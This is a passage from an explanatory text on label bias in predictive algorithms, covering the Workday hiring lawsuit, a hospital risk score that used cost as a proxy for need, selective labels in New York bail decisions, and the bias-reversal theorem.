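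In July 2024 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of *disparate impact*, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, regardless of intent. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she cited the number of rejections, the speed of some of them and the allegation of biased training data. She was deciding only whether the claims were plausible. In May 2025 she provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim, applying a similarly low standard of proof. To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must show a significant disparity and the practice that caused it, which they could in principle do without proving what the training data contained.

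Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* summarises several rulings that followed in 2026. On 1 June a judge held that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it. On 22 June Workday failed to get the claims under California law dismissed, because its headquarters in the state gave them a sufficient basis. In July Lin's court refused Workday an immediate appeal against a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age-discrimination law. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

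More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked Judge Lin to decertify the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) also reports the motion, which, if granted, would leave the group's members to sue individually. In a separate filing the same day, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

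Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. These are serious gaps in an age discrimination case. Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

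That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because people who join a lawsuit over rejections have mostly been unsuccessful, so their accounts would look similar whether or not the software had affected them. A better test would compare the rejection rates of all older and younger applicants with the features on and off, but that would require the missing ages. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

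## Hospital care: past spending used as a measure of need

Outsiders rarely learn what a developer trained a commercial algorithm to predict, which is one of the difficulties in the Workday case. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) worked with a large academic hospital to obtain one such algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, along with the patients' later bills and medical records. The label was each patient's medical costs over the coming year rather than anyone's past decision, and the algorithm predicted those costs well.

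### The program and the label

The hospital used the algorithm to choose patients for a high-risk care management program. Such programs give people with complicated health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. They are expensive, so health systems want to enroll the patients who will benefit most. Benefit is hard to predict because it is the difference between how a patient would do with the program and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and look for an algorithm that predicts need.

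This algorithm calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

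The developer's label was a patient's total medical costs in the coming year. This made cost a proxy for need, which was already a proxy for benefit. Cost was a reasonable choice because insurance claims record it precisely and sicker people get more care on average. The programs also aim partly to save money, and the most expensive patients seem to offer the largest savings. The rest of the field took the same approach. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

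### Equal costs, unequal illness

The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white, using data from 2013 to 2015. A given score corresponded to about the same later cost in both groups. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

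But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The gap arose because health care spending was lower for Black patients than for equally ill white patients, by $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, along with distrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices.

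For example, suppose care costs $2,500 per condition for white patients and $2,000 for Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five would each have costs of $10,000. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly would give them the same score, so predicting costs better would not close the gap. The Oracle Test, described earlier, should catch this kind of fault.

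Simpler comparisons would have been reassuring. Black patients had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they had many more conditions (1.9 against 1.2). They also made up 17.7% of patients above the automatic cut-off but only 11.9% of the whole sample, so anyone who checked only representation would have found Black patients overrepresented in the program.

The researchers then simulated a selection with no gap in illness between Black and white patients. They replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure relies on the conditions patients turned out to have, which a real algorithm would have to predict from the previous year's data.

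Doctors could have corrected the scores, since the hospital showed them further information about each patient they were asked to consider, but the doctors seem to have made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same proportion of patients at each score but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

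### One dataset, three labels

To find out how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time, left out race, and changed only what the model had to predict:

- total costs in the coming year;
- avoidable costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays;
- the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

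They trained on two thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model. The middle columns give that group's share of all costs and conditions in the test data.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
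| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top-ranked group. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' predictive performance as similar, but the differences are not trivial. Compared with the cost model's top group, the conditions model's top group accounted for a share of total spending about a quarter smaller and a share of chronic illness about 40% larger. Whether this is a loss of accuracy depends on which outcome the hospital cares about. The two models' top groups accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs.

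The experiment can't settle which label is best, because that depends on what the program is for. Care management increases spending on primary care and help at home, and it does not reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents the sudden crises that put people in hospital, which is a reason to predict avoidable costs. A hospital that thinks the sickest people have the strongest claim to help would predict chronic conditions instead. None of the labels in the table measures who benefits from the program.

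A later audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), shows in more detail what changing the label does. It used artificial records, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones, and converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, almost exactly the actual average of 1.36. But the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low for a large group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, and too high for everyone healthier.

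The score underrated that group, which included 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the white patients'. This difference partly explains why the score disadvantaged Black patients. Within the group, the score also underestimated the number of conditions Black patients had by 0.61 more than it did for white patients. Modenesi and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their label. Predicting conditions instead of cost reduced the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13, and removed a gap between women and men that the cost label had produced.

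### The developer's correction

After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's developer. The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

Together they tried replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, while keeping the same training process and the same inputs, which still excluded race. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that faults of this kind can be fixed without new statistical techniques, provided someone who understands the field works on building a better label.

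The 84% is impressive, but the developer measured success by chronic conditions, and the new label was partly a measure of health. A model usually does better on a quantity once that quantity is part of its target, so the result would be more convincing if the correction also reduced the gaps in blood pressure or blood sugar. The result also came from an experimental version. In 2019 the researchers and the developer were still working on a broader measure of health, which they hoped to include in a future release.

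### Which facts the model should see

Mhasawade and colleagues used the artificial records to test whether a hospital could correct a racial gap in its cost predictions by adding race to the model's inputs. Their first model predicted cost without race, and at the 55th percentile white patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score. Adding race closed that gap but widened the gap in chronic conditions, probably because Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar records, so the model now gave them lower scores.

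Mhasawade and colleagues explain such results with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. One arrow runs from illness to spending. Race is linked to spending through illness, but also by a route that bypasses illness, such as unequal access to care. This second route makes spending a biased label. Other proxies come before the thing they stand for, as when a hospital uses current blood pressure as a proxy for the risk of a later stroke. That label is biased if race affects strokes by some route other than blood pressure.

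The fairness check they use is

average outcome for Black patients with score *s* = average outcome for white patients with score *s*,

at every score *s*. The comparison of 4.8 with 3.8 conditions is an example of a model failing it. If chronic conditions are an unbiased proxy for health, a model that fails the check on conditions must also fail it on health. Passing is weaker evidence, because a noisy proxy can hide a real gap. In a simulation with 10,000 invented cases, the gap looked smaller on the noisier of two unbiased labels. The method also needs at least one unbiased proxy to start from. Mhasawade and colleagues assumed that chronic conditions were one, and they leave open how to find a biased label when no unbiased one exists.

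If a hospital has only cost as a label, it may identify patients in need better by removing some of the model's inputs. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict future cost from the same artificial records. One used all 150 available inputs, while the other used 128 inputs about current health and excluded past spending, age, sex and race. At every program size they tried, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

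Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, leaving an input out improves predictions of the true outcome, contrary to the usual advice that extra information can only help. The main condition is that, among people who are alike on the other inputs, the input is related to the label in one direction and to the true outcome in the opposite direction or not at all. Consider two patients with identical diagnoses, one of whom spent far more last year. That patient will probably spend more next year too, but may simply have easier access to doctors and be no sicker. Including past spending would then improve the cost prediction but move the wrong patient up the list. Hospitals can't check how an input relates to an outcome they haven't measured, so they have to rely on what they know about how the data arose.

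### Testing whether a model predicts the wrong thing

Psychologists who design a questionnaire for depression check that it isn't really measuring anxiety. They call this property discriminant validity. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, turns the idea into a statistical test for algorithms. The user names some acceptable proxies for the intended target and one thing the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race. The test then works as follows:

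1. Using people held back for the purpose, convert the algorithm's score into a probability for each outcome separately. This gives the probability that an applicant with this score will get good grades, for example, and the probability that the applicant is white.
2. For each person in the test data, measure how wrong each probability was, and rank the outcomes from best predicted to worst.
3. Check whether the forbidden outcome ranks worse, on average, than it would if the ranks were random.

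An algorithm passes only if the forbidden outcome ranks clearly worse. Failing is inconclusive, since there may just be too little data.

Coston did not test hospital data. The main example is a model that uses entrance test scores and college grades to predict whether law students will get above-median first-year grades. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. Coston also tested the score that COMPAS, a commercial tool, gives criminal defendants, with re-arrest as a doubtful stand-in for reoffending. The score failed for age under 25 and narrowly failed for race.

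The law school result for race is weaker than it looks, because 93% of the students were white. If the score contained no information, step 1 would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median first-year grades. Using a standard measure of error, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the error for a white student would be 0.07 for race and 0.69 for grades. The error would therefore be lower for race for 93% of students, and a useless score would very likely fail the test. This suggests that, contrary to Coston's argument, the conversion in step 1 does not remove distortions from how common each outcome is. A version of the model trained to conceal race also failed, although the correlation between its scores and race had fallen from 0.39 to 0.10.

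Coston's other figures are better evidence against the original law school model. Given one white and one non-white student, the model scored the white student higher 89% of the time. Given one student with above-median first-year grades and one without, it scored the one with higher grades higher only 63% of the time, although it had learned to predict first-year grades. These percentages do not depend on how many students were white.

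Even a perfect version of the test could have missed the fault in the hospital's algorithm if race were the forbidden outcome. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' at the 50th, so a score revealed little about a patient's race. The harm arose because the score did not reflect a difference in illness between the two groups. The test would be better suited to this case with high spending as the forbidden outcome and serious illness as the target, but only someone who already suspected the cost label would think to set it up that way.

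### Is every label a proxy?

One objection to choosing a better label is that the replacement is also a proxy. A count of chronic conditions includes only those that a doctor has looked for, diagnosed and recorded. If Black patients have less access to care, the count may miss more of their illness.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such records miss. It used data from 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Of the people whose results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment for it on record. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. Five years later, the records included 81% of the missing diabetes cases but only 31% of the missing anaemia cases.

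Some of these gaps are not doctors' mistakes, because a single abnormal result is not a diagnosis and some results return to normal. Among people whose anaemia was still unrecorded at a repeat test a few years later, only 26% still had low haemoglobin. But the gaps also differed between groups. Low haemoglobin was 14 percentage points more likely to lead to a recorded diagnosis or treatment within five years among non-white participants than white ones, and 11 points more likely in the poorest areas than the richest. Diabetes, however, was recognised more slowly among non-white participants, after adjustment for other characteristics. The direction of the error can therefore differ between diseases, so a hospital can't assume it knows which group a diagnosis label will favour.

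The objection is therefore correct about chronic conditions, but it doesn't justify using cost to measure need. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) accepts that measurement bias is inevitable and treats it as a particular problem for discrimination when it skews the label against a vulnerable group. Several imperfect measures showed that the cost label did this in the American hospital. By diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. These measures share some faults because they all depend on contact with doctors, but a blood sugar result doesn't depend on whether anyone recorded a diagnosis. Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If their doctors missed more illness as a result, the true gap in chronic conditions was larger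 than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8.

Better labels are sometimes available but harder to get. Jeong and colleagues trained models to choose which undiagnosed people to test, some on recorded diagnoses and others on blood test results. With the same inputs and the stronger of two training methods, the models trained on diagnoses found 23–29% fewer people with disease-range results than those trained on blood results. Judging the models by later diagnoses would have hidden part of this problem, because among the anaemia models trained with that method on different labels, the one that best predicted who would be diagnosed was the worst at detecting who already had low haemoglobin.

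## Bail: predicting the outcome or predicting the judge

Researchers could use blood tests to check how ill the hospital's patients were, even if the patients had spent little on care. Courts have no similar check on defendants kept in jail, because nobody can observe whether they would have come back for trial if a judge had released them.

In the United States, a defendant has a bail hearing soon after arrest. The judge can release the defendant, set a sum that the defendant must post to go free, or order detention until the case ends. In New York City, the average stay in jail is about two months. By law, judges are supposed to base the decision on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released, not on guilt or punishment. In most places, they consider whether the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. New York is one of a handful of states where judges are supposed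 to consider only the risk of a missed court date.

The intended standard is therefore unusually clear, and the record contains an outcome that seems to match it. This is partly why Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues chose bail for *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (working paper 2017; Quarterly Journal of Economics 2018). They trained one model to predict what defendants did and another to predict what judges did, which makes the study a rare direct comparison of outcome prediction with imitation.

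### The New York records

The records covered 758,027 defendants who had a bail decision between November 2008 and November 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released later failed to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues set aside about 200,000 cases for a final check and divided the rest into 443,751 for training and 110,938 for testing.

Their outcome model used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record (including past failures to appear), but not race. It consisted of many small decision trees, built one after another so that each corrected the errors of the earlier ones. They could train it only on released defendants.

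In the New York results, the study uses "crime" as shorthand for failing to appear in court, so its headline reduction in crime is a reduction in missed court dates.

The model rated a released defendant who missed court as riskier than one who didn't about 71% of the time. This alone does not show that a court should use it, because the benefit depends on how well judges already rank defendants by risk. Even a much weaker model would help if judges released people at random, but no model could improve on the decisions of judges who ranked defendants perfectly.

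The better evidence comes from the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest. Their predicted chance of failing to appear was 62.6%, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Of those released, 56.3% failed to appear, so if judges were using something they saw in the courtroom to pick out the safer defendants, it didn't help much.

### What the missing outcomes allow

Bail outcomes are an example of the *selective labels* introduced earlier. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the problem as censoring, because past bail decisions hide the outcomes a risk tool is supposed to predict.

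Suppose 100 defendants look the same on paper. A judge releases 60 and jails the other 40, and 6 of those released fail to appear in court. If all 40 jailed defendants would have appeared, the failure rate for the whole group would be 6%. If none would have, it would be 46%. The records are consistent with any figure in between, and collecting more cases from the same judge would not narrow the range, because its width is the share of defendants jailed.

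A common workaround is to assume that jailed defendants would have failed at the same rate as released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, here 10%. But the judge may have had a reason for treating them differently that the records don't show. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a judge who jails every young defendant with a gang tattoo, in a court whose files don't mention tattoos. If the tattoos do indicate risk, the failure rate among released young defendants will underestimate the risk for young defendants as a whole.

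*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions that would justify a single figure instead of a range. Among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, release must be unrelated to how they would behave if released, and every kind of defendant must have some chance of release. Researchers can use the records to detect a violation of the second assumption, but not of the first.

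*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared several methods of filling the gap across several kinds of model, and found that the choice of method could affect the results at least as much as the choice of model. Each method relied on assumptions that nobody could verify.

Once a court or lender acts on a model's predictions, the model determines which outcomes appear in the next round of training data. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model has one adjustable number, and at every value in its range the model accepts only people who turn out well. The new data therefore contain only successes, and retraining pushes the number to its maximum. One way to avoid this is to deliberately accept some unfamiliar cases, as in the hiring study described earlier.

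### Lenient and strict judges

Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, and found that these judges saw similar defendants on average. But the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the strictest fifth's release rate was 22.3 percentage points lower.

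Suppose a more lenient judge gets 100 comparable defendants and releases 90, of whom 12 fail to appear. The failure rate for all 100 is then between 12% and 22%. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, the same range applies to the stricter judge's defendants, and it is 10 percentage points wide instead of 40. If the lenient judge also released everyone the stricter judge would have released, the 30 additional releases led to 6 additional failures, a rate of 20%, which is twice the rate for the first 60.

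Even New York's most lenient judges jailed 17.1% of defendants, so some of the range always remains. Kleinberg and colleagues avoided it by narrowing the question to whom a court should jail if it wanted to be a little stricter than its most lenient judges. They took the defendants those judges had released, removed them in order of predicted risk, starting with the riskiest, until the detention rate matched that of a stricter group of judges, and counted the failures among those who were left. The lenient judges had released everyone in this exercise, so no outcomes were missing.

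The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear in court. Choosing the additional defendants by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 2.8 points more, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing the full 6.6 points more. The stricter judges could have taken all their extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

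This comparison would be unfair to the strict judges if the lenient ones were better at spotting risks that aren't in the files. The people the lenient judges released would then be safer than they appeared from their files, and the comparison would wrongly credit the model for that. Kleinberg and colleagues tested this by training a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released and using it to predict failures among those whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the predictions should have been too low, but they were about right.

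A larger change would let the model rank all defendants, which means releasing some whom judges had jailed. Here the researchers had to estimate the missing outcomes of jailed defendants from the failure rates of similar defendants who were released. With the same number of people in jail, the simulated ranking reduced failures to appear by 24.7%. With the same number of failures, it reduced the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%, a fall of 42%.

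To test how much the estimated gains depended on the filled-in outcomes, they also considered a worst case. At each level of predicted risk, they assumed that the share of defendants the most lenient judges would have jailed would all fail if released. The estimated gains shrank to about 14% fewer failures (58% of the original estimate) or 19% fewer people in jail (44%). Some gain remains because much of the improvement comes from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and the outcomes for those people are on record.

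The researchers repeated the simulation with 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, this time predicting either a missed court date or a new arrest. The ranking would have reduced either these outcomes by 18.8% or jailing by 24.5%. The data did not identify the judges, so the researchers could not compare lenient judges with strict ones, and these estimates are less secure than the ones for New York.

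### Omitted goals

A judge who ranks defendants differently from the model may be predicting badly, or may care about something the model's label leaves out. Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of missing court and looks after two children alone, while another has a 20% chance and no dependants. Releasing the parent and jailing the other is a mistake if the only goal is to prevent missed court dates, but it may be what the judge intended if the judge also wants to avoid separating children from their parents.

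Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem *omitted payoff bias*. A follow-up report on New York by the UChicago Crime Lab (2024) defines systematic prediction mistakes to include decisions driven by a wrong estimate of risk and exclude those driven by the judge's own preferences. A better forecast can help a judge who has misjudged the risk, but it won't change the mind of one who accepted the risk for the children's sake. Under New York law, judges are supposed to consider only the risk, so the second judge also departs from the intended standard, though not because of a prediction error.

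The most obvious omitted goal is public safety, since New York judges may worry about violence even though the law tells them not to. The model also did well on this goal. Of the 1% of released defendants with the highest predicted risk of missing court, 62.7% were re-arrested before their cases ended, and 4.8% were arrested for murder, rape or robbery, compared with 1.9% of all released defendants. Releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk of missing court, at the judges' own release rate, would have reduced arrests for these violent crimes by 13.3%. A model trained to predict the violent crimes themselves would have reduced them by 57.3%, and there would still have been fewer missed court dates than under the judges' decisions.

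Judges might also have been trying to limit racial disparities. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people jailed under the judges' decisions and 90.1% under the model's ranking. The researchers tried a version that jailed no more defendants from either group than the judges had, and it kept almost all of the improvement. Other versions lowered the minority share of the jail population below the judges' level and still reduced failures to appear.

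Two further checks concerned the practical limits on what judges could do:

- A full jail may have forced judges to release people they wanted to hold. The results barely changed when the researchers made the model match the city's actual release rate in every three-month period.
- Judges may have tried to hold risky defendants by setting bail they thought was out of reach, and misjudged what those defendants could pay. But among people released without any bail, the riskiest 1% failed to appear 59.2% of the time, so money can't be the main explanation.

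The files did not include employment or family circumstances, so the researchers could not test directly for a judge like the one in the example. They looked for indirect evidence in a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of sixteen judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those eight then released more low-risk defendants and fewer high-risk ones. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that judges who were already achieving their own goals would have ignored the guidelines. The evidence is suggestive, but a judge might also follow official guidelines out of deference, or because they offer some protection if a release goes badly.

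The later work still finds mistakes but makes only cautious claims about how common they are. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 32% of New York City judges make decisions inconsistent with defendants' actual risk, according to the Jerusalem Post. Because that figure is a minimum, some of the remaining judges may also have predicted risk poorly.

Kleinberg and colleagues warn against extending their argument about bail to sentencing, where a judge may properly consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, so a model that predicts reoffending better than the judge may still choose worse sentences. The simulations also assume that judges would follow the model every time. A missed court date is itself a proxy for fleeing, which the law is meant to prevent, and the label is the same for someone who flees and someone who mixes up the date.

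### A model of the judge

Imitation works worst when the people being copied share a prejudice, as at St George's, and better when their main fault is inconsistency. A judge who is tired, or who dislikes a defendant's manner, may jail someone they would have released on another day. A model trained on the judge's decisions can't predict these moods from the case files, so it learns how the judge usually treats such cases. Applying that usual treatment every time can produce better decisions than the judge's own.

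A little algebra shows when this happens. Split a judge's ratings into the part that a formula can predict from the file and the remainder. Let *R* be the correlation between the formula's predictions and the ratings. Then

judge's accuracy = *R* × model's accuracy + √(1 − *R*²) × remainder's accuracy,

where accuracy means correlation with the true outcome. Suppose *R* is 0.8 and the model's accuracy is 0.30. If the remainder is pure noise, the judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the copy is better than the original. The judge catches up only if the remainder has an accuracy of 0.10, since 0.24 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30. A judge's intuitions about a case can therefore contain some real information and still make the overall decisions worse.

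The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested the idea in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinicians had read the personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients and rated each patient as more likely psychotic or neurotic. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of test scores to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and these models had an average correlation of 0.31 with the diagnoses.

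Robyn Dawes found a similar effect in *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971), a study of the psychology department at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the same students. The predictions of a formula fitted to the committee's ratings correlated at 0.25. Dawes called this technique judgmental bootstrapping.

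These gains were small, and the models still predicted poorly. Dawes also had later ratings only for people the department had admitted, which is the selective labels problem again. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same criticism of the early psychological research on human and statistical prediction in general, and say the problem makes it hard to judge how strong that research's evidence is.

Their own test used the defendants whom the lenient judges had released, so no outcomes were missing. They trained a second model on the same facts about each defendant, but to predict whether the judge had released that person. Its training data did not include who missed court. They then simulated jailing additional defendants, starting with those the model rated most likely to be jailed by judges. The table compares the result with what the second most lenient fifth of judges did.

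| How the court picks extra people to jail | Extra detention needed for 9.9% fewer failures | Reduction in failures from 6.6 points of extra detention |
|---|---|---|
| The judges' actual decisions | 6.6 points | 9.9% |
| Model of the judges | 4.7 points | 13.4% |
| Model of the defendants | 2.8 points | 20.1% |

The model that predicted the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves. Across all the groups of judges, its improvement was about half that of the model that predicted outcomes. Since it used only the case files, whatever else the judges reacted to in court must, on balance, have made their decisions worse.

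Part of this could be a crowd effect, because a model trained on many judges averages out their disagreements. To rule that out, the researchers trained separate models on individual judges who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also outperformed the judges' actual decisions, so removing a single judge's inconsistency was enough to help.

### Errors that survive averaging

Training on many decisions removes an error only if it varies from one decision to the next. Suppose judges randomly overestimate or underestimate each defendant's risk by about 10 percentage points, and also add 5 points for anyone from a particular neighbourhood. Over 1,000 defendants from that neighbourhood, the random errors nearly cancel, leaving an average of about 0.3 points (10 ÷ √1,000). The extra 5 points remain, and the model will add them for every defendant from the neighbourhood, much as the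 St George's program applied its penalties.

The New York judges did share some errors. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the judges gave too little weight to defendants' criminal records, and a model trained on their decisions would do the same. This helps explain why the model that predicted the judges' decisions achieved only about half of the outcome model's improvement over the judges.

There is also evidence that judges share a racial bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the near-random assignment of judges in New York City to estimate the average risk of misconduct among white and Black defendants, including those in jail. They attributed two thirds of the gap in release rates to the judges' unequal treatment of the two groups rather than to differences in risk, and found evidence that racial bias was one cause of the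 unequal treatment. A model trained to predict the judges' decisions would reproduce much of that gap if the case files contained clues to defendants' race.

### Bias reversal

When a model is trained on outcomes, prejudiced judges have still chosen whose outcomes it can learn from. Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that, under certain conditions, the more biased the decision-maker is against a group, the more the resulting model favours that group. They call this *bias reversal*, since one might expect the model to inherit the prejudice.

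They present their model through police searches. An officer sees facts that go into the record, such as age and location, and also things that don't, such as how nervous a person seems. From all of this the officer estimates the probability that the person is carrying contraband, and searches if

estimated probability ≥ *c* − *τ* for a Black pedestrian,

estimated probability ≥ *c* for a white pedestrian.

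Here *c* is the downside of a search, on a scale where finding contraband is worth 1, and *τ* is the officer's bias. A data scientist then trains a model to predict whether a search will find contraband, using only the recorded facts, including race, about the people officers searched.

For example, suppose 100 Black pedestrians are identical in the recorded data. Fifty seem calm, and 2% of those are carrying something. Thirty seem nervous, and 10% of those are carrying something. The other 20 behave very suspiciously, and 40% of those are carrying something. In total, 1 + 3 + 8 = 12 of the 100 are carrying something. Suppose also that the same is true of 100 white pedestrians, and that officers search white people only when the probability that they are carrying something is at least 20%.

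| Officers' threshold for Black pedestrians | Searched, out of 100 | Found carrying, out of 100 | Found carrying, as a share of those searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no bias) | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| 8% | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| 0% (everyone searched) | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The model learns to predict the last column. When officers are unbiased, it predicts a 40% risk for both groups, far above the true 12%, because the officers searched only the most suspicious people and the record doesn't include what made them suspicious. When officers lower their threshold for Black pedestrians to 8%, the model's estimate for that group falls to 22%, while its estimate for white pedestrians stays at 40%. If the police then search everyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, they will search all of these white pedestrians and none of the Black ones.

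The proof follows the same reasoning. For people with the same recorded facts, the prediction equals their true average risk plus the average extra risk from unrecorded facts among those searched. Lowering the threshold can only add people with less extra risk than anyone already included, so the average extra risk must fall or stay the same. The threshold for white pedestrians does not change, so their prediction stays the same.

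In hiring and bail, a biased decision-maker collects fewer outcomes for the group they are biased against, rather than more, but the effect on the model is similar. A judge who demands a lower risk before releasing a Black defendant will release only those who seem especially safe in court. They will then miss fewer court dates than released white defendants with the same files, and a model trained on these outcomes will rate Black defendants as safer. Conversely, if a decision-maker favours a group, the model may treat that group worse.

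Favourable predictions are not necessarily accurate. In the search example, bias brings the estimate for Black pedestrians closer to the truth, while in hiring and bail it moves the estimates for the disfavoured group further from it. Rambachan and Roth's theorem compares what the model would learn from more biased and less biased decision-makers, and Rambachan and Roth do not claim that the resulting rules are fair.

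The same table shows that with a different label, the model inherits the bias, which is the familiar result. If the data scientist trains the model to predict whom officers *searched*, its estimate for Black pedestrians rises with the bias, from 20% to 50% to 100%. If the training data instead includes everyone and counts people who were never searched as innocent, the estimate rises from 8% to 11% to 12%. This is the same shortcut as counting every rejected job applicant as a failure.

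Reversal also depends on several features of the setting:

- Officers must record outcomes honestly. If they plant evidence on Black pedestrians or overlook it on white ones, the label itself is biased.
- The decision-maker must know something useful that is not in the files. Otherwise, people with the same file have the same risk whether or not officers search them, and the bias has nothing to distort.
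- The model must be able to tell the groups apart, from a race column or from other facts. If it can do so only imperfectly, the effect can go either way.
- The bias must take the form of a different threshold. Rambachan and Roth note that discrimination based on stereotypes might have other effects.

The result still holds when the officers make random errors of judgement, provided the errors follow a suitable distribution, such as a bell curve. But it depends on decision-makers having useful knowledge that isn't in the records. Kleinberg and colleagues found that what New York bail judges saw in court added more noise than information, which suggests that any reversal in a model trained on those judges' releases would be small.

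Rambachan and Roth illustrated the theorem with data from New York's Stop, Question and Frisk program, under which police made more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They used the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the information hidden from the model. They created biased datasets by deleting the results of some searches, setting a lower threshold for African Americans in some versions than in others. As the bias grew, the model trained on outcomes placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half of the population, while the models trained with the other two labels placed more there. Because the researchers generated the bias with the same threshold rule that the theorem assumes, the simulation shows only that the effect can appear with real pedestrians' characteristics. It doesn't show that the prejudices of actual officers had this effect on the city's data.

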